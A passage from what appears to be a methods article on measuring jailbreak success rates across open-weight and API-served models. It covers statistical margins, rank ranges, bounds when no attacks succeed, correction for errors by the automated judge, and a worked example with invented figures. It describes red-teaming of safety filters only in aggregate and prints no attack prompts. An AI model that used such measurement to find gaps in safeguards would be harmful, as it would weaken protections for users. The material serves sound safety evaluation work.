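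Testers also need to say which questions a margin applies to. NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, distinguishes performance on the exact questions in a test from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the test questions and still be too close to separate on the wider population. The wider population usually matters more, because attackers aren't limited to a tester's 200 requests. The formula for paired differences gives a margin for that population if the test list resembles a random sample from it, which is a generous assumption for a list researchers wrote by hand.

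#### Uncertain ranks

A leaderboard should give each model a range of ranks. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) describes a way to calculate this range. The tester compares every pair of models and corrects for the number of comparisons. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models that are significantly better. Its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. If two of ten models are significantly more robust than model X and five are significantly less robust, X ranks somewhere from third to fifth.

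Neuhof and Benjamini tried this on 15 models and a general knowledge test with 57 subjects. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, each model got a single definite rank. When they treated the subjects as a sample from a wider range, the ranks overlapped, and three models could each have been fourth. In a jailbreak test, the nearest equivalent to subjects is risk areas, but five areas are too few to say much about others. Neuhof and Benjamini also let the tester ignore differences below a chosen size, so that a very large test doesn't rank one model above another because of a half-point difference.

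#### No successful attacks

A measured success rate of zero also has a margin of error. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper bound of about $3/n$, which Timm and colleagues used for the two services they couldn't break. With no successes on 200 requests, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. If the judge misses a fifth of successful attacks, the bound rises to about 1.9%.

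The rule assumes independent trials, but variants of an attack often fail together. Timm and colleagues spread their 1,000 random attacks evenly over 23 core strategies, or about 43 attacks per strategy. If a service can detect one strategy, it may stop all 43 attacks that use it. Zero successes in 1,000 trials gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate of further attacks drawn from the same pool. For an attack built on a new strategy, the evidence is closer to 23 trials than to 1,000, which raises the bound to about 13% (3/23). This bound also assumes that the new strategy resembles the old ones.

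Successful attacks can overlap too. Timm and colleagues measured how many techniques each pair of attacks had in common, to avoid counting near-duplicates as separate weaknesses. Suppose a tester finds ten equally reliable jailbreaks, and any two of them share half of their combined techniques. The ten jailbreaks count as only about 1.8 distinct ones under the team's formula.

### A worked example

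Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful requests to an open-weight model and an API-served model, making one attempt per request and spending equal effort on finding attacks for each model. The tester puts a public filter around the open-weight model and adjusts it until both filtered systems reject 8% of harmless requests. The API provider agrees to switch off its filter for one run. All the numbers are invented.

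| | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | 40% | 12% |
| API-served model | 28% | 10% |

Without the provider's help or the added filter, the tester would have had only two rates, 40% for the bare open-weight model and 10% for the API service. The 30-point gap is fair for someone choosing between the two, but it is a poor measure of the difference in training. The provider's filter accounts for 18 of those points, because it cuts the API-served model's rate from 28% to 10%. The other 12 points are the difference between the two models without filters.

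For a company that plans to add the public filter, the gap is only two points, with a margin of error of about six. The test therefore doesn't show which filtered system is safer. It also doesn't show that they are equally safe, because the data are consistent with a difference of eight points.

For the weights-only comparison, the tester has to correct for the judge. On the open-weight model, the judge catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 10% of failed ones. On the API-served model, it catches 80% and wrongly flags 4%. The correction gives

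$$\frac{0.40-0.10}{0.90-0.10}=37.5\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.28-0.04}{0.80-0.04}\approx 31.6\%.$$

The judge's errors account for about half of the 12-point gap, leaving about six points. The margins below treat the two samples as independent and the judge's error rates as known.

| Comparison | Gap | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Bare open-weight model and filtered service | 30 points | 8 points |
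| Both with filters | 2 points | 6 points |
| Both without filters | 12 points | 9 points |
| Both without filters, corrected for the judge | 6 points | 12 points |

Before the correction, the open-weight model's training looks clearly weaker. Afterwards, the plausible difference ranges from six points in the open-weight model's favour to 18 points against it. The correction shrinks the gap between the models but also widens the margin of error, because dividing by 0.80 or 0.76 increases the sampling error along with the score.

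Using the open-weight model's judge rates for both models would have given 22.5% for the API-served model and a gap of 15 points, which is worse than no correction. The true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, a common summary of a judge's quality, wouldn't have revealed the problem because it is similar for the two models (0.80 and 0.76). This example shows why *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends publishing both rates as well as the summary.

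The same judge rates can't correct the filtered scores either. Applying them would turn 12% and 10% into 2.5% and 7.9%, which reverses the order. But the judge's false-positive rate is probably lower with a filter on, because the judge can't wrongly flag an answer that the filter has blocked. The tester needs either a separate audit for the filtered runs or people to read all 44 answers that the judge flagged in them.

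Pairing makes the weights-only result more precise. Suppose the judge counts attacks as successful on both unfiltered models for 44 requests, on only the open-weight model for 36, on only the API-served model for 12, and on neither for 108. These counts match the scores of 40% and 28%. The margin on the uncorrected gap falls from 9.2 to 6.6 points. The margin on the corrected gap falls from about 12 to 8.4 points, which is still larger than the six-point gap itself.

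The judge's error rates are estimates too. The interval formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* adds their uncertainty to the sampling error. If people label 100 harmful and 100 safe answers from each model, the paired margin of error grows from 8.4 to about 11 points. Without pairing, it would be about 14.

A larger test might settle the question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true six-point gap, the tester would need about 820 requests with pairing or 1,600 without, even if they knew the judge's error rates exactly. This calculation is more useful before the test, when the tester can still change the number of requests or decide that a six-point gap is too small to matter.

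### The minimum to report

A reader needs the following details to tell which comparison a score supports and how far to trust it.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Claim | The comparison, the attacker's assumed access and the smallest gap that matters |
| Requests | Their number, source and risk areas, and which developers forbid them |
| Attacks | The types, how the tester chose them, and the effort spent on each model |
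| Model | The dated identifier or exact file, the host, the precision and the test dates |
| Instructions and settings | The system prompt, chat template, temperature, reasoning level and output limit |
| Filters | Which were on, their thresholds, and the share of requests they blocked |
| Attempts | What counts as one attempt, the score at each budget, and the score for plain requests |
| Judge | Its instructions and cutoff, and both error rates for each model, with the number of human labels |
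| Harmless requests | The shares that each system refused, blocked or passed to a substitute |
| Results | Counts for each condition and risk area, paired gaps, and the sources of error that the margins cover |
| Unknowns | Anything the provider would not disclose, and any runs that ended early |

The last row matters most for API-served models. If testers don't mention hidden instructions in their report, readers may assume there are none. Writing "unknown" is more accurate and requires no extra testing.

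### Cost, access and the appeal of one number

The most practical objection is cost. In the worked example, ten attempts per request in all four conditions would produce 8,000 answers. At 1,000 output tokens each and $25 per million tokens, the output would cost $200. Human work would cost more. At three minutes per answer, labelling 200 answers from each model would take 20 hours, and searching for good attacks could take much longer.

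Testing in stages saves much of the computing. Timm and colleagues needed 240,000 attempts for their first stage, while running every attack on every request and all four leading models would take 2.16 million. A group with very little money could make one attempt per request in the three conditions open to outsiders and have people read every answer the judge flags. With the scores in the worked example, they would read 124 answers.

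The International Network says it is still an open question which steps testers with few resources should prioritize. For open-versus-closed comparisons, it seems best to reduce the number of models before cutting the filter conditions or the judge audit. In the worked example, filtering both systems instead of one changed the gap by 28 points. Four times as many requests would only have halved the margins of error, which doesn't help much if the test measures the wrong quantity.

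Many providers will refuse to switch off their filters, often understandably, since an unfiltered endpoint is valuable to attackers. The tester can then publish a range. If the service in the worked example visibly blocked 30% of requests, its unfiltered rate would be between 10% and 40%, as long as it didn't disguise other blocks as refusals. Since the open-weight model scored 40%, the tester could still say, leaving aside sampling and judging errors, that the open-weight model's training was no better than the other model's and might be up to 30 points worse.

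Alternatively, a government body that already has unfiltered access could run the requests, or the provider could run them while an outsider watches. The tester should then check that the unfiltered version is the same model as the public one. Comparing their answers to harmless requests, which shouldn't trigger the filter, would catch many differences. If a provider refuses every arrangement, the tester can still publish an as-deployed comparison and leave the weights-only question open.

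Buyers with little time won't study four conditions and eleven rows of settings, and newspapers will quote a single figure whatever the tester publishes, so the tester should choose that figure carefully. For most buyers, it should be the as-deployed rate for the product they would use, with a short label such as "10% with the provider's filter, one attempt per request, December 2026". The tester shouldn't average the conditions, because the result wouldn't describe a system that anyone can use. In the worked example, the averages would be 26% for the open-weight model and 19% for the API-served model.
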